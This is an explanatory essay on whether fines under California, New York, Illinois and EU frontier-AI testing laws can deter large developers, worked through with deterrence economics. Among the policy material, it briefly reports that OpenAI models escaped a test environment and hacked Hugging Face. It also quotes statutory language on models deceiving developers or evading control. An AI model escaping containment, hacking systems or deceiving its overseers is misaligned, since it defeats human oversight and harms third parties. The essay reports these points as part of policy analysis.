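# Whether civil penalties in AI testing laws can deter the largest developers

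## What the AI testing laws require and what a breach can cost

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Before releasing a new model, they usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. They began this testing voluntarily, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written parts of it into law. A company that breaks one of these laws may have to pay the government. American statutes call this payment a civil penalty, which does not require a criminal conviction, and European law calls it a fine.

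The largest developers take in billions of dollars a year and compete to release better models, so it is unclear whether such penalties can change what they do. The answer depends largely on what the laws punish. The American laws require less testing than one might expect. They mostly require a company to publish its own plan for testing and managing risk, and then follow it.

### Who has to comply

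California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer. SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but the state cannot seek the civil penalty from it.

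New York followed on 19 December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027. It closely tracks California's law, according to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the few differences in coverage: New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research. The computation and revenue thresholds are the same as California's.

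Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act too copies California's definitions. Companies must register and protect whistleblowers from 1 January 2027, and must keep a published plan and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice, since no developer of these models will stay out of all three. That seems right about the duties, but at the end of 2026 only California's are binding.

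### What a large frontier developer owes

The central duty in all three states is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the document in which a large frontier developer explains how it tests for and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address. The ones most related to testing are how the developer sets capability thresholds and checks whether a model has crossed them, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The other topics include the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), incident response and internal governance.

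The law here defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

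Besides its framework, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any risk assessments of models it uses only internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, though California and Illinois excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

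New York and Illinois also require registration, which California does not. To operate a frontier model in either state, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement that names its owners and contact persons. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. In New York, developers file these statements with a new office within the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules, including further reporting requirements, so developers' duties under New York's RAISE Act may grow.

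Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The developer may not have a financial interest in the auditor or make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The auditor checks the company's conduct against its own paperwork, and the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe.

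### Testing, and following one's own testing plan

None of the three statutes lists tests that a developer must run, sets a score that a model must reach, or bans the release of a model that does badly. SB 53 requires a framework describing how the company "approaches" assessing dangerous capabilities. The company decides which capabilities to look for, how hard to look, and what result would make it hold a model back.

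A developer that makes specific safety promises can face greater legal exposure than one that makes vague ones. Suppose a company promises in its framework to have outside biologists test every major model for weapons-related abilities before release, then skips the test in a hurry to match a rival. California's Attorney General can sue it for failing to comply with its own framework. If another company's framework says only that it will consider external testing where appropriate, and it skips the same test on an equally capable model, it has probably not broken the law.

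The law limits how far a company can exploit this. A framework that left out one of the ten topics would not comply, and failure to publish a compliant framework is itself punishable. The transparency report also exposes thin testing, since a company must summarise what it assessed and what it found. But a developer can rewrite its commitments. SB 53 allows material changes to a framework if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it does not require the justification to be a good one. A developer under pressure can therefore lawfully drop an inconvenient commitment, though with some public embarrassment, and a fine for breaking the commitment can at most encourage the developer to rewrite it instead.

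Legislators chose this design deliberately, and it has defenders. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with a group under Scott Singer, explains that rules written too early may lock in the wrong practices, while rules written too late leave the public exposed. SB 53 tries to avoid both problems by trusting companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and giving public bodies the means to check what they claim. John Bailey similarly argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, that lawmakers should begin by making companies disclose what they do, because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes, however, that much of SB 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claim to follow.

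If the Brookings observation is right and the leading developers were already doing what their frameworks describe, the penalty only has to stop them from backsliding when a commitment becomes expensive. That is probably important when developers are racing each other, but it is a much smaller task than making a reluctant company test properly in the first place.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It covers every provider of general-purpose AI, meaning any company that places a broadly capable AI model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. All providers except some open-source ones must keep technical documentation of their models, including how they were tested. Article 55 places further duties on providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The presumed threshold for this category is 10^25 operations of training computation.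 These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A provider that runs no evaluation therefore breaches the Act, whatever it has promised in its own documents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers.

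### The penalties compared

The table compares the four regimes. The last row shows whether each law's own enforcement provisions expressly allow an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
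| Punishable acts | Missing or defective document; false statement; unreported incident; departure from own framework | The same four | The same four, plus failure to have an independent audit | Breach of the Act's rules for these providers; withholding information or supplying it wrongly; ignoring a measure the Commission requests; refusing access for an evaluation |
| Charge for a missing disclosure statement | None (no such statement) | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | None (no such statement) |
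| Who enforces | Attorney General, by suing | Attorney General, by suing; the state office for the daily charge | Attorney General, by suing; the state emergency management agency for the daily charge | European Commission, by its own decision |
| Express injunction | Only for employees in whistleblower cases | None | None | None in Article 101, but the Commission can request corrective measures and fine a refusal |

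New York's original text, which survives in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), let the Attorney General seek injunctive or declaratory relief alongside a penalty. The current provision, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), authorises only a civil penalty. California's law expressly provides for an injunction only to stop retaliation against a worker who reported a danger. SB 53 and the Illinois Act both preserve remedies under other laws, so the absence of an injunction clause does not necessarily rule one out, but a state lawyer who wanted an order to halt a release would have to find the power elsewhere.

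The three penalty clauses set penalties per violation but don't say how to count violations. If a company skips a promised test and then sells the model for six months, a court could count one violation, one for each version released, or one for each day of sale, and these totals could differ by a factor of more than a hundred. New York and Illinois set a daily charge for missing disclosure statements, so a defence lawyer could fairly argue that legislators would have written a daily charge into the per-violation clause too if they had wanted one. A court will have to decide how to count violations, and whether two breaches that the Attorney General proves in the same lawsuit are a first violation and a later one or two first violations.

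The daily charge is small. A company that ignored the disclosure requirement for a year would owe $365,000, about a third of the maximum penalty for a first violation, plus its unpaid fees.

Because the duties overlap, one lapse can breach several laws. From 2028, a developer that departs from a framework it uses in all three states could face up to $3 million for a first violation ($1 million in each state) and up to $7 million for a later one. No state's clause gives credit for a penalty already paid in another. The totals could be higher if courts count more violations, but the ceiling for each one is low. SB 53's ceiling is one thousandth of the smallest property loss that the statute treats as a catastrophe, and it is the same for a late filing as for a skipped test for weapons-related abilities. In setting a penalty below the ceiling, the only factor the statutes direct a court to weigh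 is the severity of the violation. They do not mention the company's size or what it gained from the breach.

### How the Commission sets a European fine

The European cap, by contrast, grows with the company. For a provider with worldwide turnover (total sales in a financial year, or revenue in American usage) above €500 million, the cap is 3% of that turnover. For smaller providers, it is €15 million, which is 3% of €500 million. Turnover includes sales outside AI, so the cap is much higher for a conglomerate that earns most of its money elsewhere than it would be if only AI sales counted.

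The Commission may fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The American clauses have no general requirement of fault, apart from the allowance for good-faith statements, so a state's case is easier to prove in this respect. But a state Attorney General has to persuade a court before the company owes anything, whereas the Commission investigates, decides and fines in its own name, and the provider has to go to court to overturn the decision. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026.

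Under *Article 101*, the European Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings and lets it respond. If the Commission still finds an infringement, it sets the fine according to its nature, gravity and duration, taking into account what is proportionate and appropriate. The maximum of three per cent is therefore for the worst cases. A brief, careless failure to hand over a document should cost far less than two years of releasing models without the required evaluations.

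The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made, either in talks with the Commission about a particular risk or under a code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet the Act's duties. Article 101 leaves open whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. A provider that signed the code and mostly kept to it can plausibly expect some leniency, but if it quietly ignored the code after signing, the Commission may have evidence that the breach was deliberate.

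Every fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". This phrase, standard in EU legislation, gives the Commission a legal reason to ask whether a proposed sum would discourage the company. The American penalty clauses have no equivalent. The provider can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine and can cancel, reduce or raise it. Appealing against a lenient fine could therefore leave the provider with a larger one.

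### How the American caps came down

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws carried much larger penalties. California's began as SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Its penalties were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A cap set this way rises as training runs get more expensive, without legislators having to amend it.

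Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, dropped that formula. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first analysed the bill in mid-2025, it left the amount of the penalty open and still included audits, starting in 2030. A later version set the maximum at $10 million. In September 2025 the legislature cut it to $1 million, and the committee listed the cut among amendments meant to answer opponents' concerns. The same amendments narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, confined the framework duty to companies above the $500 million line, and added the good-faith exception for false statements. The final Act also omitted the audits. Jason Winshell, a reporter for the San Francisco Public Press, attributed the changes to lobbying by the technology industry in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell,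 2025). His account and the committee's both indicate that the tenfold cut was a concession to get the bill passed.

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would then pass agreed changes in a follow-up bill, called a chapter amendment, as is common in New York. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes the amended law as more closely aligned with California's. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed the injunction power. Morrison Foerster's summary of the amended Act lists no ban on risky releases.

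The reason given for New York's changes was alignment with California's law, which is a sensible reason for most of them. A company that can write one framework for every state saves money and probably writes a better framework. The argument is weaker for the penalties, because a company that obeys the law pays none in either state and so gains no convenience from matching caps. California had cut its maximum penalty to win over opponents. Alignment spread that concession to New York, which lowered its own maximum to move closer to California's, and then to Illinois, which enacted New York's figures.

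### Proposals to strengthen the laws

The caps were still unchanged in early December 2026, but pressure to change SB 53 had been growing since the summer. That summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

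The episode exposed a gap in what the penalties cover. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that injures nobody would count only if it caused harm on the scale the law defines as catastrophic, or if the model deceived its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, concluded that the law did not apply, and reported Wiener's view that the narrower scope had been a mistake. The sponsors of a new bill call the point unclear. Either way, a developer that had kept silent about such a hack would have had a reasonable argument that it owed no report, and so no penalty.

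Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the new bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026 and explains it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It would require developers to report incidents like the summer's within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Unlike SB 53, it would also require them to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the large companies, and California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. The bill would classify companies as large frontier developers if they spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, replacing the current revenue test. The strictest rules would then cover a company with huge research costs and little income.

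Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, describes it in the commentary *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". He also endorses SB 27, a more aggressive companion bill that would limit the share of computing power developers may devote to AI research and set minimum spending on safety and security. The California Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta co-sponsor both bills. Only Bonta's office can sue for a penalty under SB 53.

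## How deterrence theory works out a sufficient penalty

Whether a penalty deters people depends on more than its size. A $60 parking fine works well on a street that wardens check every hour but badly on one they check twice a year. Its effect also depends on how much the driver saves by not paying for a space. Economists who study law enforcement combine the gain from breaking a rule and the chance of being penalized into a single condition for deterrence.

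Most of them start from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. He needs no special theory of criminal character, because on his account offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs and not in their basic motives. Someone who gains Y from an offence, and pays a penalty f if convicted, has an expected utility of

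p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction and U measures how much the person values a given sum. Now let the offender be a company that cares only about money and judges a gamble by its average result, an attitude economists call risk neutrality. The expression then shrinks to Y − pf. If g is what the company gains from a breach compared with obeying the law, and F is the penalty, the company breaks the law when

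g > p × F

The product on the right is the expected penalty. The detection probability p is the probability that someone discovers the breach, the state proves it, and a court or regulator imposes the penalty. Craswell notes in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) that the company's decision depends on what it believes p to be, rather than on its true value.

Suppose again that a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every major model. Skipping the test on its next model would save the company $20 million, mostly because it could start selling the model sooner. The company puts the chance of a penalty at one in ten. A penalty of $100 million, five times the gain, would not deter it, because the expected penalty would be $10 million, only half the gain. To meet the condition for deterrence, the penalty has to exceed $200 million.

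At the same odds, one violation under California's $1 million cap carries an expected penalty of at most $100,000, so the cap deters only breaches worth less than that. California could reach $200 million only if a court counted about 200 violations and imposed the maximum for each. New York and Illinois would each need 68 violations, if a court treated every one after the first as a later violation. The EU's 3% cap passes $200 million once a provider's turnover exceeds about $6.7 billion, though the Commission would have to impose a fine at or near the maximum.

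The next table varies the chance of a penalty and leaves everything else as it was.

| Chance of a penalty | To deter a $20 million gain, the penalty must exceed | A single $1 million penalty deters only gains below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 million | $1 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $500,000 |
| 10% | $200 million | $100,000 |
| 1% | $2 billion | $10,000 |

Better detection cannot make up for a low cap. Even if California caught and punished every breach, a developer that paid the penalty for one violation would still be $19 million better off.

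### Stopping the breach or charging for the harm

Setting F above g/p aims at complete deterrence, where the penalty is high enough that the company chooses not to act. F must exceed g/p because, as Huang (2016) points out in *The Equipoise Effect*, taking away an offender's net gain only returns the offender to where it started. Huang admits that his own earlier work treated removing the gain as enough. That error grows when detection is uncertain. If the developer faced an order to hand over the $20 million (disgorgement) one time in ten, it would lose only $2 million on average.

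The second target is F = h/p, where h is the harm that the breach causes to others. Polinsky and Shavell set it out in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), a survey of the field, and Craswell calls it the multiplier principle. If the state punishes one violation in four, p is 1/4 and the penalty should be four times the harm. The company's expected penalty then equals the harm, so it commits the breach only if its gain is larger.

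Suppose that skipping the biologists' test raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The average harm is then $100 million and the harm-based penalty is $1 billion. The company runs the test, as it would if the penalty were just above $200 million. The two penalties lead to different choices when the harm is smaller than the gain from skipping the test. If skipping it raises the chance of disaster by only one in 100,000, the average harm is $10 million and the harm-based penalty is $100 million. The company skips the test, because it saves $20 million and expects to pay $10 million in penalties. On the harm-based view that is the right outcome, because the test would have cost $20 million and prevented $10 million of harm. A penalty above $200 million would have made the company run the test anyway, which is over-deterrence.

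Becker's essay contains both targets. If every offence causes more harm than gain, and catching offenders costs nothing, he recommends punishments high enough to eliminate the offence. If some offences bring more gain than harm, he sets the fine equal to the harm from one more offence plus any cost of catching the offender. Hylton's *The Theory of Penalties and the Economics of Criminal Law* (2005) reconciles this second rule with Richard Posner's view that penalties should deter completely. In Hylton's model, the choice depends partly on whether people could bargain over a right at a lower cost than the state could enforce it. This helps little with AI testing, because a developer cannot bargain in advance with the unknown victims of a disaster, so the choice has to rest on whether the harm exceeds the gain.

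For testing laws, the case for complete deterrence is stronger. The developer's $20 million overstates what society gains from the skipped test, since part of it is probably revenue the company takes from a slower rival. A harm-based penalty lets the company count that revenue as a benefit. The harm is also very hard to estimate. Nobody can say with confidence whether a missing test raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and the harm-based penalty would be ten times larger in the first case. By contrast, much of the evidence about the gain is in the company's accounts and emails.

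However, Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, show that a penalty equal to the gain fails if the court underestimates the gain even slightly. If an act brings in $1,000 and the court puts the gain at $950, the offender profits by $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. In the developer's case, an estimate of $19 million would produce a penalty of $190 million, and the breach would still be profitable. A penalty based on the $100 million harm would still be ample, at $950 million, if the court underestimated the harm by 5%.

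They also worked through a numerical example with a million potential offenders, whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. When courts misjudged each by up to $1, social welfare fell 32% below its ideal level under gain-based penalties and less than 1% below it under harm-based ones. When the maximum error about harm rose to $25, the losses were 35% and 4%.

That is a good reason not to aim exactly at g/p, but a weaker reason to base an AI penalty on harm. The errors about harm in the example were small compared with the range of harms, while estimates of catastrophic AI risk can easily differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. A legislature can meet the objection more simply by starting from a high estimate of the gain and adding a wide margin. Craswell, following earlier work by Robert Cooter, explains why the margin may do no harm. If the rule is clear and courts apply it without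 error, a company that obeys never pays the penalty, so a penalty of $400 million changes its behaviour no more than one of $201 million. Both conditions are hard to meet, and much of the later theory concerns what happens when they are not met.

### Why a huge fine cannot replace inspection

Inspectors, lawyers and courts cost money, while a fine, apart from the cost of collecting it, only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker concluded from this that if offenders are risk neutral, the state can save on enforcement by halving the chance of punishment and doubling the fine, because the expected penalty stays the same. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to almost no inspection and an enormous fine. For example, California could investigate so rarely that the developer's chance of a penalty fell to one in 10,000, and then charge just over $200 billion.

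Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, in which case the chance of a penalty falls as its size rises. Suppose the state replaces a 10% chance of a $200 million penalty with a 1% chance of a $2 billion penalty, expecting the same deterrence because the expected penalty is $20 million in both cases. If courts impose the larger penalty only half as often as planned, the chance of a penalty is 0.5% and the expected penalty falls to $10 million. The EU's proportionality requirement would raise the same difficulty.

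Attitudes to risk further complicate the trade between detection and severity. Becker cites early studies of seven serious crimes across American states, in which the probability of conviction usually affected offending more than the severity of the sentence did. In his model, this means that the offenders liked risk. A small chance of a ruinous penalty deters such people less than a good chance of a moderate one. Murder, robbery and car theft are poor guides to how an AI company makes decisions, and the evidence on companies needs separate treatment. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that a state can trade detection for severity at a constant rate. If the people who run AI developers are unusually willing to take risks, as founders of risky companies may well be, rare inspections would deter them less than the product pF suggests.

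### The reason not to do something worse

A penalty also affects which breach a company chooses. If the law punishes theft and murder equally, a thief has no legal reason to spare a witness. More harmful acts therefore need higher expected penalties, so that someone who has decided to offend still has a reason to choose the lesser offence. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, named this idea marginal deterrence.

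SB 53's single cap for every kind of breach works against this. Assume that the developer has skipped the biologists' test and must now write its transparency report. If it admits the omission, the Attorney General will almost certainly notice, and the company should expect to pay close to $1 million for one violation. If it falsely reports that the test took place, it commits two violations, but the chance of a penalty goes back to one in ten, so the expected penalty is $200,000. The cap therefore gives the company a financial reason to conceal the breach. To remove that reason, the maximum penalty for the false statement alone would have to exceed $9 million.

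Courts can preserve some gradation by fining trivial breaches far below the ceiling. A court that fined an admitted omission $50,000 and a concealed one the full $2 million would make honesty cheaper. But it would do this by reducing the penalty for skipping the test, which was already far too small to deter developers. A low ceiling forces this compromise. With a ceiling in the hundreds of millions, a court could fine an honest offender heavily and still fine a dishonest one much more.

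### Rules that nobody can read precisely

If the developer's framework promises "thorough" testing but does not mention outside biologists, the company has to guess what a court would count as thorough. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Calfee and Craswell (1985) find that such vagueness can lead a company to do either more or less than the law requires.

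In their model a company chooses how far to go with some harmful activity, which here could be the amount of testing that it leaves out. Going further benefits the company and raises the expected harm to others, L. The company does not know exactly what the law permits, so it faces a probability q that a court will hold it liable, and q rises as the company goes further. If it loses in court it pays for all of L. At the point where society would want it to stop, the company's net benefit from going slightly further is

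(1 − q) × L′ − q′ × L

L′ is the extra harm from that small step, and q′ is the extra probability of liability. The first term is the part of the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for, which encourages it to test too little. The second term reflects the higher chance that a slightly worse record will make the company pay for all of the harm, which encourages it to test more than society needs in order to avoid liability. The company under-complies if the first term is larger and over-complies if the second is larger.

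Multiplying the penalty by 1/p is therefore right only in special cases. Where companies already tend to over-comply, the best multiplier is lower than 1/p and can be less than one. Calfee and Craswell also consider a fixed fine, which does not vary with the harm. The fine that leads companies to the right level of care is then L′/q′, the extra harm from a small lapse divided by the extra chance of punishment it brings. The right fine thus depends on how quickly the chance of punishment grows as conduct gets worse. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), legal uncertainty hurts companies when larger deviations from the law bring a higher probability of enforcement.

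Critics of large fines can use this result. Suppose the standard is vague, the fine is $200 million, and an extra $2 million of testing would cut the chance of a penalty from 10% to 8%. The tests would save the company $4 million in expected penalties, so it would run them even if they revealed nothing useful, and it might delay a valuable model to do so. With a $1 million fine, the same tests would save $20,000, so the company would not run them. A vague standard is therefore a reason to be careful about setting a very large penalty, but it does not make a small one effective.

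The AI laws also differ from the model in who sets the standard. Calfee and Craswell treat vagueness as something that courts and legislatures impose on a company, but a frontier developer writes much of its own standard and can loosen it. If a legislature raised the penalty without specifying more of what a framework must contain, developers could comply better but also write vaguer frameworks, and it would be hard to predict which effect would be larger.

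### Prices and sanctions

The condition g > pF treats a penalty as one more cost, like rent or electricity, and so does not distinguish prices from sanctions. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) defines a price as money paid for doing what the law permits, such as a charge for driving into a city centre, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what the law forbids. A price makes the cost rise smoothly as a person does more of the activity, while a sanction makes it jump when the person crosses the legal line.

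Living Economics, an educational website, argues in its summary of Cooter's article that the exact size of a penalty may matter less than choosing the right rule, because most people obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable sanction. The sudden jump in cost for breaking the rule reinforces this habit. Some people still treat a sanction as a price. They discount it by the chance of getting caught and decide whether the offence is worth the money.

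The AI penalties look like sanctions on paper. New York and Illinois charge three times as much for a later violation, whereas a price does not usually rise for repeat purchases. The EU also requires fault, which a price would not. Treating the penalties as sanctions also makes sense because a legislature has to know what the harm costs to set a price, and little is known about h. But a sanction has to make breaking the law noticeably more expensive than complying. For the developer in the example, breaking the law adds $100,000 in expected penalties against a gain of $20 million, which a company that treats penalties as prices would consider very cheap.

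A company that obeys laws because they are laws would run the test whatever the penalty. Becker's condition does not describe such a company, so calculations of pF underestimate how often it will comply. Real companies contain both people who think this way and people who weigh the penalty. A safety team may regard the framework as binding while the finance department treats the penalty as an expense, and the outcome then depends on who decides the release date. How companies have responded to penalties of different sizes is a separate, empirical question.

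### Managers who do not pay the fine

In practice, a manager decides to skip the test and the company's owners bear the fine, whereas the analysis so far has treated the company as a single person. Polinsky and Shavell's survey covers this as one of the main extensions of the theory, called the principal-agent relationship, between someone who assigns a task and the person who carries it out.

Suppose first that the company would gain from the breach but its manager hesitates. A legislature might try to deter the manager with a personal penalty of $500,000. With a one-in-ten chance of being penalised, the manager faces an expected penalty of $50,000. The company could outweigh that with a $100,000 bonus for meeting the release date, a small fraction of its $20 million gain. Hylton, in *Deterrence and Antitrust Punishment*, generalises from price-fixing and other breaches of competition law: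 a firm with an incentive to break the law can almost always induce its agents to do so if they face only modest punishment. Small personal penalties are therefore a poor substitute for an adequate penalty on the company.

The conflict can also run the other way, when a penalty deters the owners but not the manager. If the penalty is $300 million, the breach costs the company $30 million on average and is no longer worthwhile. But the head of the product team, who receives $2 million if the model launches by June and expects to be working elsewhere before any case reaches court, may still skip the test. Setting F above g/p gives the owners a reason to prevent breaches, but they still have to control their staff, for instance by letting the testing team block a release or by reclaiming bonuses after a violation. In this example, preventing the breach is worth up to $10 million to the owners.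 Under a $1 million cap, they profit when the manager skips the test and have no financial reason to prevent it.

### Companies that could not pay for a disaster

No penalty can take more than the offender has. If the developer had only $150 million left after paying its lenders, fines of $200 million and $2 billion would both cost its owners $150 million. The expected penalty could not rise above $15 million, and skipping the test would be profitable. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 article on the problem that such a party has too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in the dangerous activity.

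Where the possible harm is a catastrophe, even a very rich company is judgment-proof. Suppose there were no testing law, and a developer worth $50 billion only had to compensate the victims of any disaster its model caused, with courts always holding it liable. The biologists' test lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, which is worth $100 million to society. Because the company can lose no more than its $50 billion, the test saves it only $5 million on average. The test costs $20 million, so the company would not run it.

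A fine for the missing test avoids much of this difficulty, because the state can collect it before anyone comes to harm. The fine only has to exceed g/p, so just over $200 million is enough, which is about 0.4% of the company's value. Here p is the chance that someone notices the missing test, which is far higher than the chance of a disaster. A fine that is small relative to the company's wealth can therefore lead the company to run a test when the prospect of trillion-dollar liability could not.

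This solves only part of the problem, because the company still has to be able to pay the fine. A company with billions in revenue may be unable to pay if it spends all of it on computing power. Weak detection can also raise the penalty beyond what the company can pay. If the chance of a penalty fell to one in 1,000, the harm-based penalty would be $100 billion, twice the value of the company. The company could still pay a little over $20 billion, which would be enough to deter the breach.

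## Four views on whether the fines can deter

Deterrence theory gives a formula for a sufficient penalty, but lawmakers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about which numbers to put in it. Some think the American caps on fines are too low. Others would tie the cap to the company's turnover, as the EU does. Defenders of a modest cap reply that being caught hurts a company far more than the fine does, or that a heavier fine would do harm. Still others think no fine could be enough and want the state to approve models before release or make developers pay for whatever harm they cause. Several people hold more than one of these views. For example, a legislator can vote for a small fine as a first step and still want a much stronger law.

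### A million dollars is too little

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay from January 2026, warns that SB 53's $1 million penalty "may prove trivial" beside the revenues and market values of the companies it covers. When Newsom signed the law, the San Francisco Public Press had reported that the five Bay Area companies the law covered were together worth almost $5.7 trillion. An investor with $5.7 million spread across them in proportion to their value would bear $1 of a maximum penalty.

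The newspaper also divided the penalty by the 50 casualties in the law's definition of a catastrophe, and got $20,000 per life. That misreads the law, which penalizes developers for breaching their own duties, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill confirms. A company could therefore owe $1 million even if its model has hurt nobody. If the model did kill people, their families would have to sue under other laws.

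The sponsors of the original bills evidently wanted larger fines. Wiener in California, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores in New York, had all backed bills with maximums ten times higher. Hochul's first counter-proposal set $1 million for any violation, according to The American Prospect, so the legislators probably won back the $3 million for later violations in the final law. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) still called the stakes "modest". Bores nonetheless presented the outcome as progress, saying in City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) that the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

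Safety groups complain that the duties are too weak as well as that the fines are too small. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework had promised, which OpenAI denies. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, calling the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Because the law requires so little, it depends on companies keeping their own promises, and a fine capped at $1 million does little to make them keep a promise that has become expensive.

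The Stanford essay adds that injured people cannot sue under SB 53, so every case depends on an Attorney General with hundreds of other priorities. If that office can pursue only some breaches, the expected penalty is even smaller than the cap.

Restoring the original figures would have a limited effect. For the developer that saves $20 million by skipping a test, even New York's original $30 million maximum for repeat violations would be a deterrent only if the chance of paying it were greater than two in three. A fine that is large enough today might also be too small in a few years, because the companies are growing fast.

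### A fine that grows with the company

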